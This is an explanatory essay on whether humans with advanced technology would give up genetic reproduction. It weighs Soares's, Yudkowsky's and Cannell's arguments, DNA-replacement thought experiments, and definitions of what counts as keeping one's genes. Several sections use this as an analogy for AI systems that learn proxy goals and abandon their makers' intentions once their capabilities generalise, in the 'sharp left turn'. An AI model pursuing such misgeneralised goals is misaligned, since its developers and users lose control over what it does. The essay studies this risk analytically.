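# Would technologically empowered humans give up genetic reproduction?

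## The claim and the argument it belongs to

The abandonment claim is a forecast that people with advanced enough technology would mostly stop passing on their genes. They might copy their minds onto computers, have children whose cells run on something other than DNA, or raise digital descendants. They would do so willingly, because what they want from life and from their children doesn't depend on genes. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence make this forecast to support an argument about AI systems. If natural selection shaped human minds so thoroughly for genetic reproduction, and people would still give it up for something better, then AI systems may likewise abandon the goals their makers train them to pursue.

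The current round of this dispute began in 2022 and has run mostly in essays and comment threads on LessWrong, an online forum where people who worry about AI publish. Following it requires a little knowledge of evolutionary biology and demography.

### What selection favoured and what people want

Inclusive genetic fitness measures how well an organism's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives, weighted by relatedness. A child carries half of a parent's genes, and a sibling's child carries a quarter. These fractions count only genes inherited from the same recent ancestors, since any two people share nearly all their DNA. A woman who raises two children does as well as a childless neighbour whose help lets her own brother raise four children he could not otherwise have raised, because two halves and four quarters both add up to one. In the dialogue *Are humans misaligned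 with evolution?* (2023), Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, explains that relatives count because they carry many of the same genes, and that this overlap is strong among close kin and fades with distance.

Genes that raise an organism's inclusive fitness become more common in later generations, and genes that lower it become rarer. This happens whether or not the organism knows about inclusive fitness, a concept the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out only in 1964.

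Organisms instead have proxies. A proxy is something a mind wants because wanting it used to serve the goal for which selection shaped that mind. Hunger is the simplest case. Apes that felt hungry ate, so they were more likely to live long enough to breed and pass on the genes that build hunger. Sexual desire works the same way. So do the wish for status and the love of children, though the details are more debatable. For most of human history, acting on these wants was closely tied to spreading one's genes.

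Contraception already lets people have sex without reproducing. Love of children is a harder case because it is much more closely tied to fitness. A mother who loves her two children seems to be doing just what selection favoured, but her behaviour cannot show whether she cares about her genes as long as the children she loves are also the ones who carry them.

### Why AI researchers make the comparison

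Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. They start with a very large set of numbers that determine how the system responds. A training program scores the responses and shifts the numbers slightly in whatever direction would have improved the score, and it repeats this an enormous number of times. Natural selection is slower and much cruder because it works through births and deaths, but in both processes variants arise and results determine which of them persist. Both test behaviour, so two animals or two AI systems that do the same thing for different reasons do equally well.

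Suppose a developer trains a program on a video game in which a coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level. Training may produce a program that seeks the coin or one that simply runs to the right, and the two will score identically until somebody moves the coin. A proxy can be mistaken for the real goal for as long as conditions stay the same. Researchers call conditions off-distribution when they differ from those in which selection or training shaped the mind.

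Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute based his case for pessimism about AI on this analogy. His essay *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) describes a "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities begin to carry over to fields far outside its training. He expects the system's alignment, the match between what it pursues and what its makers intend, to fail at the same moment. His "central analogy" is that "optimizing apes for inclusive genetic fitness" (IGF) did not make "the resulting humans optimize mentally for IGF".

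Soares grants that apes could not have done otherwise, since they could not reason about genes. His point is about humans, who can. People now understand the evolutionary purpose of eating and sex, yet they still eat because food tastes good, and they invented condoms. They would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of a meal with a calculation of its effect on their fitness. Soares also notes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not comparably eager to replace their tastes with the deliberate pursuit of fitness.

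Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky offered an explanation in *AGI Ruin* (2022) for why abilities should carry over to new conditions when goals do not. Steven Byrnes quotes and reconstructs it in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). A creature with false beliefs makes bad predictions and runs into trouble, which pushes its thinking towards accuracy, and good methods of thinking work nearly everywhere. Wants get no equivalent correction, because a want that produces the right behaviour in every training situation isn't penalised for aiming at something else in other situations.

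Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, adds that humans changed their own conditions. They generate ideas, discard the ones that don't hold up and build on the rest. This process has produced hormonal birth control, ice cream and video games, none of which existed when selection was shaping human appetites, and it keeps moving people into conditions unlike those they evolved in. The abandonment claim depends on the process continuing until it produces options as different from contraception as contraception is from anything available on the savanna.

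An obvious objection is that natural selection has no purposes, so humans cannot betray it. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell's opponent, who writes as TekhneMakre, came to accept much of this and stopped describing evolution as having aims of its own. The argument needs only the narrower comparison he kept, in which a process selected very hard for one thing and produced minds that try to do another. This version survives the objection, but it shows only that such a mismatch can happen, not how large it will be in any other case.

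### Why the dispute moved to the future

Both sides accept that people vary enormously in how far they promote their own genes, and that many hardly do so at all. They disagree about how to judge the species as a whole.

Humans have done very well in numbers, with a world population that reached about 8.30 billion in July 2026, according to United Nations projections reported in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026). Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, takes the size of the human population as proof that natural selection succeeded with us.

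Birth rates give a different impression. At 1990 birth rates, the average woman would have 3.31 children, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. For 2026, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University calculate a figure no higher than 2.19, just under the roughly 2.20 needed to keep the world's population steady in the long run. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they concede that the gap could be a measurement error and put more weight on the downward trend. The world's population will still grow for some decades, because the large generations born earlier are still having children.

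A pessimist can also ignore population totals and ask how many descendants people could have had if they had been trying. Byrnes remarks that if men wanted above all to spread their genes, they would be bidding their life savings for the chance to donate sperm. By this standard nearly everyone falls short, even though the species has done extremely well compared with other apes. More population data would not settle the disagreement, because the two judgments use different standards.

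Still, the pessimists have the harder case to make, because Soares fears a catastrophe from AI in which almost nothing its makers cared about survives, and small families are a weak analogy for that. Cannell argues that a failure on that scale would look like a species that became intelligent, lost interest in reproducing and died out, and archaeologists have found no such species. Even with a birth rate well below replacement, humans would take many generations to come close to extinction.

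The pessimists reply that the decisive test has not happened yet. People can already have sex without having children, but except through adoption or donated eggs or sperm, they cannot have the children they want without passing on their genes. The fact that they keep having children is therefore little evidence of whether they care about the children or the genes. TekhneMakre, in the dialogue with Cannell, calls today's mismatch "fuzzier" than the one to come. He expects it to become plain once humans have the power to arrange things as they like, since they already say they are aiming at something other than fitness. The abandonment claim gives the pessimists the catastrophe their argument has lacked, a future in which humans flourish by their own standards but have almost no genetic fitness. Cannell answers that this is speculation and cannot yet count as evidence.

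### The claim in five steps

The argument is easier to examine in pieces. It has five, and it can fail at every one of them.

1. People value proxies, not genes. Parents want a child to love, and want that child to be healthy and perhaps to take after them; they have no separate wish that particular molecules should persist. This is wrong if descent itself, a child's being one's own flesh and blood, is part of what many parents want, and would still be part of it after they had thought the matter through.

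2. Technology will separate the two. One imagined means is DNA replacement, a treatment that swaps the DNA in a person's cells for other molecular machinery carrying rewritten information. Another is uploading, which means copying a brain in enough detail to run the mind on a computer. The separation may never come, if the technology proves impossible or if it always leaves out something that people care about. It may also be less complete than it looks, if the new medium preserves the old genetic information and one counts that as keeping one's genes.

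3. People will take the alternative. Valuing something other than genes does not guarantee this. They may find the offer repellent, or distrust whoever makes it, or prefer the familiar way of having children for reasons that have nothing to do with fitness.

4. Enough people will do so, for long enough, that few human genes remain. A majority is not sufficient. If a minority refuses, goes on having genetic children and passes its reluctance down to them, the human gene pool may shrink for a time and then recover.

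5. The pattern tells us something about AI. It may not, if natural selection and the training of AI systems differ in the respects that matter, or if a prediction about what humans would do cannot support a conclusion about what machines will do.

The whole argument is less likely to hold than any single step. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give the whole argument about a one in three chance. The steps also rest on different kinds of evidence. Researchers can ask people now what they value in having children, but they can only predict how people would respond to an offer that no one can yet make, and what their descendants would do over the following centuries.

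The final step is somewhat separate from the others. Someone could accept that humans will abandon their genes but think this has no bearing on software, or could expect humans to keep their genes forever and fear AI for entirely different reasons. The claim alone also doesn't imply that abandonment would be bad, and several of the people predicting it are in favor of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares are the main defenders of the claim. Yudkowsky explicitly predicts that many people who want children would accept DNA replacement for them if it made the children healthier, and that more intelligent people would be more willing to accept it. Soares holds that loving one's children and caring about their genomes are separate things that happen to have gone together so far.

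Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, says that he would take such an offer for his own children but expects most people to turn it down. He gives more weight to the fact that people still have children than to a choice nobody has faced. Cannell is the main opponent, though he disagrees with less of the argument than it first appears. In the discussion under *Evolution Solved Alignment*, he says that he hopes for some eventual "decoupling" from genes, since the alternative is to be fruitful and multiply forever. He also expects replicators other than genes to matter more and more (a replicator is anything that gets copied with variation, so that selection can act on it). TekhneMakre took this as an admission that Cannell is himself misaligned with the process that made him. Cannell replied that it didn't show much, because he is one man and not a species, and he was about to have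 a child anyway.

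## Thought experiments about children without DNA

Ordinary family life rarely separates loving children from passing on genes, so defenders of the abandonment claim invent offers that do. Some offers let people have children to love without passing on their genes. Others let people pass on more genes but take away nearly everything else. Refusing the second kind of offer is much weaker evidence for the claim than accepting the first.

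### Everything for the genes

In the LessWrong post *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares (So8res) makes readers several hypothetical offers. In one, which does not involve children, a visitor proposes to replace a person's enjoyment of scenery and art with a module that better serves the functions this enjoyment evolved for, such as leading people to settle in safe places with plenty of food. If the person worries that art lovers find mates more easily, the visitor will raise their attractiveness just enough to compensate. Someone who wanted only fitness would accept, but Soares would refuse. He invites anyone who objects to check whether they are really concerned about their number of descendants or just defending something they enjoy.

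Soares also imagines a harsher offer, which is to kill a person now and use the atoms of their body to build something that spreads their genes as effectively as those atoms can. A mind that wanted only genetic fitness could hardly get a better deal. Soares turns it down, but he would eagerly accept the same deal, including his death, if the thing built from his atoms pursued his own considered values, partly because he would expect it to bring him back before long.

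People who refuse these offers show that they want other things besides genes, but they may still care about genes. A woman who cares a great deal about passing hers on could still turn down the lethal offer, like everyone else, because she also wants to stay alive.

One commenter, PashaKamyshev, would even consider the milder offer. He wrote that he might give up his enjoyment of sights for ten more children with his wife, if having them was painless, the family had the means to give them a good start, and he lost no practical ability along with the pleasure. But those children would carry his genes, so his answer doesn't separate the two either.

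Soares comes closer to the point when he asks about children who "transition to silicon", exchanging their living cells for computer hardware. He asks whether a parent would protest that this destroys almost all the value at stake. The children would survive without their genes, and he expects their parents to go on loving them. But a parent could deeply regret the loss of her genes and still say that most of what mattered had survived. The question also concerns children whom the parent already loves. People go on loving a child through illness, injury and estrangement, so their love for a child who has changed is weak evidence of which child they would have chosen to have.

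### The DNA replacement offer

Yudkowsky put the best-known version to Patel in a 2023 interview. A parent can have children who are much healthier, a little smarter and a bit more cheerful if all the children's DNA is replaced with a sturdier material. Their cells would age more slowly, avoid DNA damage, and keep the chemical marks that maintain a cell's type, such as skin or nerve. The children would still take after their parents. Patel objected that a gene copied into another material has still spread, so Yudkowsky made the condition stricter. The new material would carry completely rewritten information, with none of the old information transferred. How much this revision matters depends on what one counts as keeping one's genes.

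Patel thought most people would refuse to have children without DNA. Yudkowsky agreed that the offer would sound strange to them, but he expected the strangeness to matter less to more intelligent people, who adapt more easily to odd ideas. He acknowledged that this reply was awkward, because anyone who refuses can be told they would accept if they were smarter, so no refusal could count against the prediction. Patel also objected that even if very intelligent people accepted, most people aren't that intelligent, and a gene's success depends on how many people pass it on.

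Yudkowsky then set intelligence aside and supposed instead that all the parent's friends had already accepted the offer. He asked whether anyone would still choose sicker, less clever, less good-looking children out of attachment to one particular molecule. Patel guessed that people would, but admitted that nobody knew. He said he wouldn't assume that people would choose to have four eyes because four eyes judge distance better. Yudkowsky answered that people don't already want extra eyes, whereas parents already go to some lengths for their children's health. That is a fair reply about the benefits, but Patel could still be right that people would refuse. Extra eyes would put many people off because they change what a human body is, and cells without DNA might put them off for the same reason.

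Both men said that they would take the offer for their own children. Yudkowsky emphasized this, and complained that Patel was defending imaginary people whom he could make as stubborn as he liked. Patel said that he didn't think these people were stupid, only less weird than the two of them. The two men's agreement is very little evidence about everybody else, because both like the idea of re-engineering the human body.

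Yudkowsky also made a shorter argument. Anyone today could fill a jar with copies of their own DNA using polymerase chain reaction, a standard laboratory method that repeatedly doubles DNA. Patel had not done this, so Yudkowsky called him misaligned. The example shows that people don't want as many copies of their DNA molecules as possible. But inclusive genetic fitness counts offspring, and DNA in a jar produces none, so even someone who cared intensely about having genetic grandchildren would have no reason to fill the jar.

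In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the offer in *A lot of people want kids*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treatment they describe replaces a person's DNA, makes the person immune to every illness and lengthens their healthy life. They assume that it leaves personality alone and has no harmful side effects, so that reasonable caution about new medicine doesn't decide the question. They expect some people to refuse at first, but think the treatment would become ubiquitous once it was proven and cheap. In their view, this would show that humans like children and families but don't care about propagating DNA.

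This treatment works on people who already exist. If a mother's grown son takes it, she has still conceived and borne a genetic son, but she loses the genetic tie to any children he has afterwards. A couple deciding before conception would face a starker choice, because their child would never have carried their genes.

### Readers who refused

Some of Soares's readers told him that they did care about genomes. PashaKamyshev wrote that he obviously wants his children to have them. He had held Soares's view eight years earlier, but changed his mind after marrying and having a child. He also dislikes genetic engineering, doubts that a person could exist without a genome, and thinks uploading is impossible. Since he doubts that children without genomes are possible, he has hardly weighed having them, and it is hard to tell from his refusal how much he values genes.

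Another commenter, "the gears to ascension", wants children to keep everything the genome now makes bodies and minds do, except the harmful parts, and expects to see it all run on a computer one day. A faithful move to silicon would satisfy this commenter, but Yudkowsky's complete rewrite presumably would not.

Shoshannah Tekofsky identifies with what she calls a bloodline, a strain that runs through the generations of her family. She says her attachment doesn't extend to every gene, such as those behind her mediocre eyesight. Tekofsky had also argued that some people do maximize their fitness. She withdrew that claim in a note at the top of a follow-up essay, now titled *Deprecated*, after commenters persuaded her that she had been using "optimizer" more loosely than Soares. Her remark about her bloodline doesn't depend on the withdrawn claim.

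Martin Randall doubted that asking a mind about imaginary choices could reveal what it wants. People who say they would give up all enjoyment of beauty for more descendants make a bad impression, which harms their fitness, so a mind that cared only about fitness would say no too. Alex Flint replied that people can still ask themselves the question privately. Randall thought that even private answers would lean towards the acceptable one, since people lie badly and do better when they believe what they say. His point weakens the refusals as well as the acceptances, because a parent who would put her own genes before her child's health may not admit it, even to herself.

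### What accepting would prove

Suppose, though, that the offer were real and parents took it. A small model shows how much one could conclude. Say that a parent values an option by adding two things together. One is the benefit it brings the child, B. The other is the share of the parent's genome that the child carries, s, multiplied by a weight, w, for how much the parent cares about that share:

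value = B + w × s

An ordinary child gets no special benefit and carries half of the parent's genome, which gives a value of 0.5w. A child with a complete rewrite gets B but carries none of the parent's genome. Everything else the parent loves about the child is the same in both cases and cancels out, so the parent accepts the rewrite when B is greater than 0.5w.

Suppose the benefit B is ten healthy years. Accepting the offer then shows only that a mother's w is below twenty healthy years. A mother with a w of 19 values the lost share at nine and a half years of her child's health, so she accepts, as would a mother who cares nothing for genes. Their choices would differ only if the benefit were less than nine and a half years.

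| Parent's w, in healthy years | Worth of the half share | Offer of 10 years | Offer of 5 years | Offer of 1 year | Offer of no benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | accepts | accepts | accepts | doesn't mind either way |
| 4 | 2 | accepts | accepts | refuses | refuses |
| 19 | 9.5 | accepts | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| 30 | 15 | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |

Parents who care nothing for their genes and parents who care a fair amount would give the same answer to an offer of perfect health for children without DNA, so their answer doesn't show how much they care. Pessimists should recognise this problem from their own complaint about training AI systems. If a coin is always in the same place during training, we can't tell whether the program has learned to seek the coin or just to go to that place.

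A clean test would offer parents no benefit for giving up genetic reproduction. A clinic could offer a couple a child with their genes or a child without them, where both children would be equally healthy, clever and similar to their parents. Parents with a w of zero would have no preference. Both procedures would have to be equally routine, since most people decline an unusual operation that does nothing for them. The clinic could then ask how much the couple would pay for the child with their genes, and the price would measure 0.5w directly. Soares's thought experiment about silicon children comes closest to this test, because he mentions no benefit. But he asks only whether the loss would be nearly total, and a parent with a w of 4 could honestly say that it wouldn't.

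Adding grandchildren to the model makes acceptance more likely. Suppose that every descendant has two children, that the benefit passes down, and that the parent cares about all descendants equally. Two grandchildren would each carry a quarter of the parent's DNA, so the parent loses another 0.5w to the rewrite, but the grandchildren gain twenty years between them. Over the two generations, the benefit is thirty years and the loss is w, so the parent accepts if w is below thirty. Adding four great-grandchildren brings the benefit to seventy years and the loss to 1.5w, which raises the limit to about 47. The limit rises because each descendant's share of the parent's DNA halves with each generation, while the benefit to each descendant stays the same. This overstates the case somewhat, since a refusal now wouldn't stop the grandchildren from choosing the treatment for themselves.

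### Buying out a small attachment

The pessimists can accept all of this and keep their forecast, which doesn't require parents to be indifferent to their genes. A parent with a small w gives up her genes once the alternative offers enough of the other things she wants, and better technology lets it offer more. If Anyone Builds It allows that some people care about their genes a little, but suggests that some of them may mainly enjoy beating the competition and would compete over how many DNA-free children they had if such children became ubiquitous. It also argues from precedent that whenever a technology has given people more of what they like, such as tastier food or sex without reproduction, they have accepted the trade.

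Precedents such as contraception are weaker than they look. A couple who use contraception because they don't want a baby this year lose nothing they want. They reduce their genetic fitness, but they weren't thinking about that. Parents who accepted DNA replacement would know exactly what they were giving up, and they would mind if they placed any weight on it (w > 0).

A small w can also determine the choice when parents have a third option. Suppose that doctors could repair the child's existing genes and gain 9.8 of the ten healthy years. A complete rewrite would then add only 0.2 of a year, so a parent with a w of just 1, who values the half share at half a year, would choose the repair. If parents could pick changes one at a time, they would replace the genes that cause disease and keep the rest, because replacing the rest would do the child almost no good. Tekofsky, for example, could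 have a child who is genetically related to her but doesn't inherit her eyesight.

So the forecast holds only if a rewrite is much better than a repair, not just better than doing nothing. Soares gives a general reason to expect this: the best way of getting something often lies at an extreme, where things that ordinarily go together tend to separate. A body designed from scratch might well outdo any body still built from human genes. No one knows by how much, and in this model that gap matters as much as w. A commenter under *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* worried that gene editing alone could do the damage, once people could alter living bodies to have any traits they liked. In this model, that would happen only if people wanted a great many traits that their families had never had.

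### What else is in the offer

Health is only the most obvious factor mixed in with the genes. Distrust of the treatment is another, and it makes parents more likely to refuse. If a parent's distrust weighs as much as twelve healthy years, she will refuse an offer of ten even if her w is zero. The supplement assumes the treatment is safe, but readers who imagine the scene can't be sure they have set their unease aside. PashaKamyshev worried about losing his spatial reasoning along with his enjoyment of sights, although Soares had promised a module that would do the same work. A refusal is therefore no better evidence that people care about genes than an acceptance is that they don't.

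Yudkowsky had all the friends accept in order to remove the strangeness, but other parents' acceptance also makes refusing worse for the child. In a school where nobody else ever falls ill, the one pupil with ordinary DNA would miss lessons, lose playmates and perhaps find it harder to get insurance later. The benefit of accepting might rise from ten years' worth to sixteen, and a mother with a w of 30, who turned down the original offer, would now take it. The treatment could spread to every family even if many regretted what they gave up for it, so its ubiquity wouldn't show what the supplement says it would.

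Parents might also care whether the child would still feel like their own. In another LessWrong thread, one user argued that people do care about their bloodlines, pointing out that couples mostly adopt as a last resort. Another user also preferred having children to adopting them, but denied that genes were the reason. This user would happily let doctors change a great many of the children's genes to make them clever, strong and free of disease, as long as they seemed "really mine" and perhaps had their mother's eyes. If most parents feel this way, they would take the offer provided the child was recognisably theirs.

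The feeling that a child is "mine" is harder to separate from descent than that reply suggests. In a comment on Soares's essay, James Payor argued that people long ago already had some sense of the multitude of their descendants and the power of their family, and that he shares some of these values. Quintin Pope, who disagreed with him about AI, granted that they had ideas of this sort, though no idea of genetic fitness itself, and thought modern people were more likely to value those older ideas. Someone who wants descendants in this sense might accept a child with rewritten cells whom she had conceived and carried, but feel nothing for a digital child that a company had assembled to look like her. Yudkowsky's offer avoids the problem by promising that the children will still be similar to their parents. To keep that promise, whoever designed the new cells would have to restore what gives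 a family its looks and temperaments, much of which was in the DNA they had removed.

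## What would count as keeping one's genes

When Patel objected that a gene copied into another material has still spread, Yudkowsky changed his offer, but neither of them defined what it takes for a gene to survive. The definition matters because if a woman uploads her mind and keeps a file of her genome on the same computer, she has lost all her genes by one definition and none by another.

### Five things one might count

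People in this dispute count at least five different things, often without saying which.

1. DNA molecules. On this view genes survive only while DNA carries them. That is less literal than it sounds, because hardly any of the atoms last. A child starts with the DNA of one egg and one sperm, and its body builds nearly all the rest out of food. What continues is the kind of molecule and an unbroken chain of copying.

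2. The sequence, in any medium. DNA has four chemical letters, so two binary digits are enough to record each one. One copy of the human genome runs to about 3.1 billion letters (strictly, base pairs), which comes to 6.2 billion bits or some 775 megabytes. A memory stick could hold it.

3. Working information, meaning whatever makes a body or a mind work and reproduce. Two quite different sequences that build equally good bodies carry it equally well.

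4. Frequency relative to rivals. Many genes come in several variants, which compete for the same place in the genome. A variant succeeds when its share of those places rises.

5. The total number of copies, whatever share of the population they make up.

A copy can be defined by its molecules, its sequence or its working information. Frequency and total number are ways to score copies, so anyone who uses them must also decide what counts as a copy.

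### A gene that spreads while its species shrinks

Cannell scores humanity by how many copies of its defining genes exist. A reader of *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* objected that natural selection favours variants that increase their relative frequency, not their total number. A gene's frequency and number usually rise together, but TekhneMakre gave an example in which they don't. Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but every copy of A makes the whole species, carriers included, reproduce slightly less.

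Some invented numbers make the result easier to see. Take an island of 1,000 people where, for simplicity, each child has one parent and inherits everything from that parent. Ten islanders carry A. People without A have one child on average, minus 0.0001 for every copy of A on the island, and carriers have 0.05 more than that. In the first generation carriers average 1.049 children and everyone else 0.999. The rule for A's share is:

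new share = old share × (carriers' average children ÷ all islanders' average children)

This takes A from 1% to about 1.05%. Carriers keep their advantage of 0.05 however common A becomes, so its share rises until everyone has it. By then the population has settled at 500, because 500 copies of A exactly cancel the advantage. A has gone from 1% to 100%, while each gene that all the islanders shared from the beginning has gone from 1,000 copies to 500.

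Carriers of TekhneMakre's gene B, by contrast, have slightly fewer children, but each copy helps everybody. B dies out, though the species would have been larger with it. TekhneMakre added that selection comes closer to favouring large numbers while a species still has room to grow, but that a species soon fills the space available to it.

Cannell replied that a gene like A may fail in the long run, and that species have evolved defences against genes that spread at their carriers' expense. TekhneMakre answered that selection happens overwhelmingly between variants within a gene pool, and very little between whole species. Another commenter thought frequency an absurd measure of success, since a gene that cut its species from a million members to ten would get a perfect score if all ten carried it. That is a fair objection to calling the outcome a success, but it doesn't show that selection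 would have prevented it. A commenter on *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* called absolute population growth a concept from ecology, not evolution.

Gene frequency cannot measure how a whole species is doing, because the frequencies of all the variants at any one place in the genome add up to 100% whether the species has eight billion members or eighty. Cannell has to count copies, since he asks whether humanity has flourished. Frequency is the right measure for his opponents' question, which is whether people behave as selection favours.

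### From embryo selection to simulated ancestors

Fertility clinics already offer embryo selection. A clinic makes several embryos from a couple's eggs and sperm, tests their DNA and transfers the one the couple prefer. Each embryo carries half of the mother's genome, so her choice affects which half she passes on but not how much. Suppose she has one ordinary copy of a gene and one that raises the risk of heart disease. Without testing, each child has an even chance of getting the risky copy. If she always picks an embryo without it, her fitness stays the same, but she passes on no copies of the risky variant and, on average, twice as many copies of the ordinary one.

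A commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* complained that the debate confuses these two levels, since inclusive fitness is a property of organisms, while genes have frequencies. Inclusive fitness is also an approximation. In *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017), the philosopher Jonathan Birch defends it as a way of organising research, but thinks its assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly in any real population. Biologists devised inclusive fitness for organisms that inherit their genes from their parents, and there is no settled way to apply it to a child whose genome came from a company.

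Editing 1,000 variants would leave a child's genome almost unchanged, though it sounds far more drastic than choosing an embryo. One person's genome differs from the reference sequence, the standard genome scientists use for comparison, at roughly four to five million sites. A thousand edits would affect 0.02% to 0.025% of those sites, or about one letter in six million across the child's two genome copies. At 1,000 new edits per generation, changing four million sites would take some 4,000 generations, or 100,000 years. But if all parents chose the same 1,000 improvements, the variants they replaced would vanish from the next generation, even though every family kept practically its whole genome.

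Recoding changes the DNA sequence of genes but not the proteins they make. Cells read protein-coding DNA in three-letter words, and several words often have the same meaning, so an engineer can replace one with another and get the same protein. Biologists have already done this throughout the genome of a bacterium. Parents might want recoding because it can protect against viruses. Once engineers have removed a word from the genome, they can also remove the cell's machinery for reading it, and a virus that uses the word can no longer make its proteins. Protein-coding DNA makes up less than 2% of the human genome, so a recoded child would keep at least 98% of the letters and all of the proteins. The child would still lose far more of the old sequence than one with 1,000 edits, even if their body worked the same way.

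An uploaded woman would keep her genome only if someone had stored its sequence separately. A brain scan would record how her neurons connect and behave, and nobody could read a genome off that. Simulated ancestors raise the same difficulty. A simulation of medieval villagers could reproduce their talk and quarrels without modelling any cells. If it did model cells, its programmers would need the villagers' real genomes or would have to make up plausible ones.

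In the table, the frequency and number columns count DNA in living people unless the entry mentions something else.

| Case | DNA molecules | Sequence | Working information | Frequency against rivals | Total copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | kept | half of each parent's, as usual | kept | parent's share the same; chosen variants gain | same |
| Editing 1,000 variants | kept | nearly all kept | kept, perhaps improved | replaced variants lose; the rest hold steady | same except at 1,000 sites |
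| Recoded genome | kept | at least 98% kept | kept | old spellings lose | same except at recoded sites |
| Old sequence in a new molecule | lost | kept | kept | zero, or the same if the new molecule counts | zero, or the same if the new molecule counts |
| DNA replacement, with rewritten information | lost | lost | kept only if any working design will do | zero | zero |
| Upload, genome on file | lost with the body | kept, but idle | the mind's kept; the body's unused | zero | zero in people; one or more files |
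| Upload, no genome on file | lost with the body | lost | the mind's kept; the body's lost | zero | zero |
| Simulated ancestors | none | kept if the simulation includes real genomes | kept inside the simulation | depends on whom the programmers simulate | zero in people; possibly vast in simulation |

Embryo selection and light editing don't threaten human genes under any of these definitions, except for the particular variants that parents reject. People would have to go much further, to rewritten cells or uploading, for the abandonment claim to hold, and whether those count as abandonment depends heavily on the definition.

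A single person's choice also matters less than a row of zeros suggests. If a mother has only children with rewritten cells, her line of descent ends, but many other people still carry nearly all her variants, along with the genes that all humans share. The zeros would describe the species only if almost everyone made the same choice.

### Information without the DNA

One forum critic of Yudkowsky argued that a change of medium is no loss, because selection acts on information that copies itself and DNA is only a convenient molecule for storing it. Cannell agrees that the information matters, not the medium. RNA viruses support this view. Influenza stores its genes in RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and evolves so fast that vaccine makers have to keep updating the vaccine. Many biologists also think that early life used RNA before DNA, which would mean that our own ancestors once changed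 their medium and prospered. Insisting on DNA therefore looks arbitrary.

This helps only with the row in which the old sequence moves into a new molecule. Yudkowsky replied that his offer rewrites the information too, which puts the case in another row. The critic's answer was that if the rewritten child's body performs and reproduces as effectively as before, the information relevant to selection has survived and only the sequence of letters has been lost.

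A child whose body works and can reproduce does not necessarily preserve its parents' genes. Otherwise, a couple could preserve theirs by adopting a stranger's healthy child. To count as the parent's, information has to come from the parent through some chain of copying. In a complete rewrite, the chain starts with the engineers. Suppose a firm sells one design to a million families. The design is a replicator with a million copies, and it may be very successful, but none of it came from the people raising the children.

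The critic's argument works better for a partial rewrite. Close to half of the human genome consists of sequences that once copied themselves from place to place within it, or their remains. A designer who left most of them out and kept every gene that does something useful for the body would discard over a billion letters of a parent's sequence. Yet it would be odd to say the child had lost close to half of what the parent had to pass on.

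Nobody can yet say how much would be left, though. Asimov Press' *How Much Information is in DNA* explains that "information" has several mathematical definitions, whose differences are often harmless elsewhere but matter a lot for DNA. Two bits per letter measures storage space, while other definitions measure how far a computer could compress the sequence. The article argues that what people intuitively mean by the information in a genome needs a new definition, and that science doesn't yet know enough to calculate it. A parent who cared about passing on her working information therefore couldn't check how much of it a redesigned child had received.

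Cannell also expects a future civilisation to run enormous numbers of simulated ancestors, which would preserve and multiply the information in human DNA. A commenter replied that such a civilisation would probably simulate people at play, in love and on adventures, because people enjoy those things. Evolutionary success would look more like a world full of programs trying to copy themselves, and simulated humans might fill only a small part of the available computers.

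This commenter guessed that the future would contain about 1% of the possible copies, and called that a failure. Cannell would call it a partial success if even a few million humans remained, in biological bodies or in detailed simulations. He pointed out that nobody thinks the world's richest people have failed at being rich because they own a small fraction of the greatest possible fortune. But five million people would be about 0.06% of today's population, and the pessimists could say they had forecast that future. The two sides would therefore need to agree on a threshold as well as a unit.

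### What the past can settle

Byrnes thinks we cannot tell from the evolutionary record which definition is right. In the discussion under *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he lists several goals that selection might have been optimizing for: copies in literal DNA molecules outside any simulation, copies that may also be in accurate simulations, or copies in any format that does the same job as DNA. The list could go on forever, and the history of life so far is exactly what one would expect under each of them. If humans move to another molecule or upload themselves, that will be a great success by some definitions and a total failure by others. The video game with the coin has the same ambiguity.

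The point is a good one about storage media, since for billions of years our ancestors stored their genes only in DNA, and selection never distinguished the molecule from the information it carries. It doesn't extend to all five criteria. A variant's frequency and its total number of copies diverged in the past whenever it spread at the expense of its species, and there the biology supports TekhneMakre. Cannell called arguments over the exact definition nitpicks. That is right for his claim about the past, since humans are numerous however copies are counted. But he has conceded that the definition matters for the future, telling TekhneMakre that he was somewhat misaligned if fitness meant literal DNA molecules, and increasingly aligned with more general versions.

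Kaj Sotala, who also writes on LessWrong, doubts that selection has a single goal. In his view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and selection targets the traits themselves, favouring different ones as circumstances change. Some bacteria make a toxin and an antidote that protects them from it. Selection favours making both when neighbouring bacteria are vulnerable, and neither when the toxin no longer kills them and only wastes energy. Sotala contrasts this with AlphaGo, a program trained to play the board game Go, which was always rewarded for winning, however its tactics changed. On his account, people who love and raise children are still doing one of the things selection shaped them to do, whatever those children's cells contain.

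One reply granted that calling fitness the objective is sloppy shorthand, but denied that the favoured traits are arbitrary. Pale moths become common where pale moths survive better, and dark moths where dark ones do. Survival and reproduction explain both changes, so the reply argued that it is more accurate to say selection favours them than to say it favours either colour. It made an exception for a breeder who picks a colour arbitrarily and then arranges the moths' surroundings to suit it. Another commenter observed that the same history can be described as selection for traits or for fitness. Animals that grew long fur in the cold and short fur in the warm were under selection for a single rule, "long fur if cold, otherwise short", and a rule long enough to cover every environment would amount to fitness itself.

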